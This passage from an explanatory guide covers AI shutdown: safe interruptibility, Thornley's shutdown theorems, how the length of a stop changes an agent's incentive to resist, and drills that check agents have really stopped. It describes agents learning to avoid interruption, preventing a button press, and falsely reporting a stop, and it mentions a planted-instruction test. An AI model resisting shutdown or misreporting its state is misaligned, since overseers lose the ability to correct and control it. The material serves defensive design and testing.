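An agent that learns from experience can come to avoid stops without reasoning about them. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), use the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors or fetch more valuable ones from outside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it indoors. If fetching a box earns 10 points, sorting one earns 6, and rain interrupts half the trips, the robot averages 5 points per trip outside and learns to stay in, although its owner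 wants the boxes fetched.

Orseau and Armstrong propose treating an interruption as a temporary change in how the robot behaves, and keeping that change from affecting what it learns. Some learning methods already do this by scoring a trip on what the robot could have earned if it had kept making its own best choices, instead of on what happened after the person stepped in. The robot then keeps valuing the trip at 10 points, however often it rains. They proved that such a robot eventually learns the same behavior as one that nobody interrupts, provided the interruptions leave it enough chances to explore.

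This property, called safe interruptibility, removes one way an agent can learn to avoid being stopped. It doesn't cover an agent that infers from a description of its situation that a stop would keep it from finishing its task. It also suits a pause better than a lock-out, because the proof assumes that the robot resumes work and keeps learning.

### Thornley's shutdown theorems

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the design goal as an agent that people can safely turn off, that neither blocks nor causes shutdown, and that otherwise does its job well. In *The Shutdown Problem* (2025), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proved three theorems about why such an agent is difficult to design.

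*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) explains that the first theorem concerns an agent that can lower the chance that somebody presses its shutdown button, raise that chance, or leave the button alone. Suppose the agent values what it will achieve at 10 if nobody presses the button and at 4 if somebody does. If *p* is the chance of a press, the expected value is 4*p* + 10(1 − *p*).

| What the agent does | Chance of a press | Value to the agent |
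|---|---|---|
| Prevents pressing | 10% | 9.4 |
| Leaves the button alone | 50% | 7 |
| Causes pressing | 90% | 4.6 |

This agent will try to prevent the button press. If the two values were reversed, it would try to cause it. Thornley's proof assumes, among other things, that the agent's preferences are consistent and that it doesn't care about tampering with the button for its own sake.

The second theorem shows that making the agent value both outcomes equally is a fragile solution. Suppose the agent is indifferent between being stopped after paying four invoices and paying ten without being stopped. If it then finds a way to pay eleven, and it prefers eleven to ten, it must also prefer paying eleven without a stop to being stopped after four. It then has a reason to protect itself from the button. An agent that cares enough about small differences to do good work will keep running into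 such cases.

According to Thornley's third theorem, a more patient agent, one that cares more about later results, can be willing to give up more now to manipulate the button. Patience also makes an agent useful for long projects, so designers can't simply remove it.

Designers can use the theorems to identify which assumptions to drop, so the problem may still have a solution. Thornley suggests training agents to have no preference between a shorter run and a longer one, even when one of them is slightly improved. Such an agent would still prefer eleven invoices to ten in runs of the same length, but the extra invoice wouldn't make it prefer to keep running. It remains uncertain whether training can reliably produce such an agent in realistic conditions.

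### Does a lasting lock-out give more reason to resist?

An agent like those in Thornley's theorems usually loses more from a permanent stop than from a temporary pause, and the difference grows the more patient the agent is. Suppose an agent's work is worth one unit an hour. If it values each hour half as much as the hour before, it loses 2 units from a permanent stop and 1 from a one-hour pause. If it values each hour only 1% less than the hour before, it loses 100 units from a permanent stop and still only 1 from the pause.

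Even an agent whose goals match its users' goals may avoid asking permission if a refusal causes too large a loss. In the off-switch example, waiting was worth 0.6 because a refusal had a value of 0. If every refusal also triggers a lock-out that delays other useful work, for a loss of 1.5, waiting is worth 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1.5 = 0, which is less than the 0.2 from acting without asking. Designers should therefore keep the loss from ordinary refusals small and use the lock-out only when there are signs that something is wrong with the agent itself.

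The effect of a stop on an agent's task depends on more than how long the stop lasts. If an agent has to finish by five o'clock, a pause at ten to five may be as bad for its task as a permanent stop. But if its only goal is to get the invoices paid, a stop does little harm to that goal when a clerk pays them while the agent is off. A lock-out that a person can reset also gives an agent a reason to persuade that person that it is safe, which an irreversible suspension does not.

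All of this describes idealized agents that weigh outcomes consistently, and a language model may not behave like one. But some models interfered with shutdown in controlled studies in 2025 and 2026, including one by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish cited in *ShutdownMod* (2026). Researchers could test whether a stop's duration affects this by telling models that the stop will last an hour in some trials and forever in others.

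Until there is good evidence on this, the safest approach is to make the agent's preferences irrelevant. The program can begin every stop by cutting off the agent's tools without warning, and the manager can decide afterward how long the stop should last. By then the agent can't act on any reason it has to resist.

### Testing whether agents have stopped

A system can report that it has stopped when it hasn't. *Human Control* (2023), a mathematical treatment of shutdown, distinguishes an AI's decision to obey from whether the AI and any agents working for it have actually shut down. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military supply system in which an officer suspends the AI's authority to redirect shipments. The screen confirms the order, but a second agent keeps redirecting shipments through another service.

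Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a stand-down drill, in which an organization tells its agents to stop and then checks that they have lost access and are no longer doing anything. The check should cover agents working as a team, since the July attack on Hugging Face showed that agents can do things together that a test of each one alone would miss. Tsipursky describes a version with harmless simulated tasks. Adapted to the wholesaler, it might go like this:

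1. On a test copy of the payment system, the clerk gives the agent several tasks. They include an email waiting to go out, a payment scheduled for an hour later, and work for a sub-agent.
2. The manager suspends the agent halfway through.
3. Somebody else checks the records of the test bank and the mail server for any activity after the stop. Tsipursky warns that a green light on a dashboard is not enough evidence.
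4. The same person confirms that the agent's credentials no longer work and that the logs recorded what happened.
5. The team waits until the scheduled payment is overdue, in case it goes through anyway.

After testing the stop, the clerk should test the lock-out by trying to undo it. She could open a new session, restart the server, and resend an old reset command. None of these should bring the agent back. As a separate test, Tsipursky suggests planting a false instruction in a document the agent has to summarize, to see whether the agent obeys it. The wholesaler could plant a false order to shut down.

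One successful drill is weak evidence that the stop works. If a stop fails one time in ten, a single drill will miss the problem 90% of the time, and ten drills will all miss it about 35% of the time. The agent might also cooperate because it recognizes the drill. The wholesaler can guard against this by replacing the model with a script that ignores the stop and keeps requesting payments. If none of the script's requests get through, the stop doesn't depend on the model's cooperation.

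Companies can now buy some of this protection. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* reports that the security firm announced a kill switch in November 2026 that shuts down an agent, blocks it from launching again and cuts off its network access. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security firm, told Cybernews that the harder part is knowing which agent to stop in time and proving afterward what it did. A drill can test this too if the manager isn't told in advance which of several agents will misbehave.

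The team should also time the drill, from the first sign of trouble to any agent's last action. If that takes twelve minutes, the wholesaler can rely on its stop to block payments that the bank holds until four o'clock, but not to block instant transfers.
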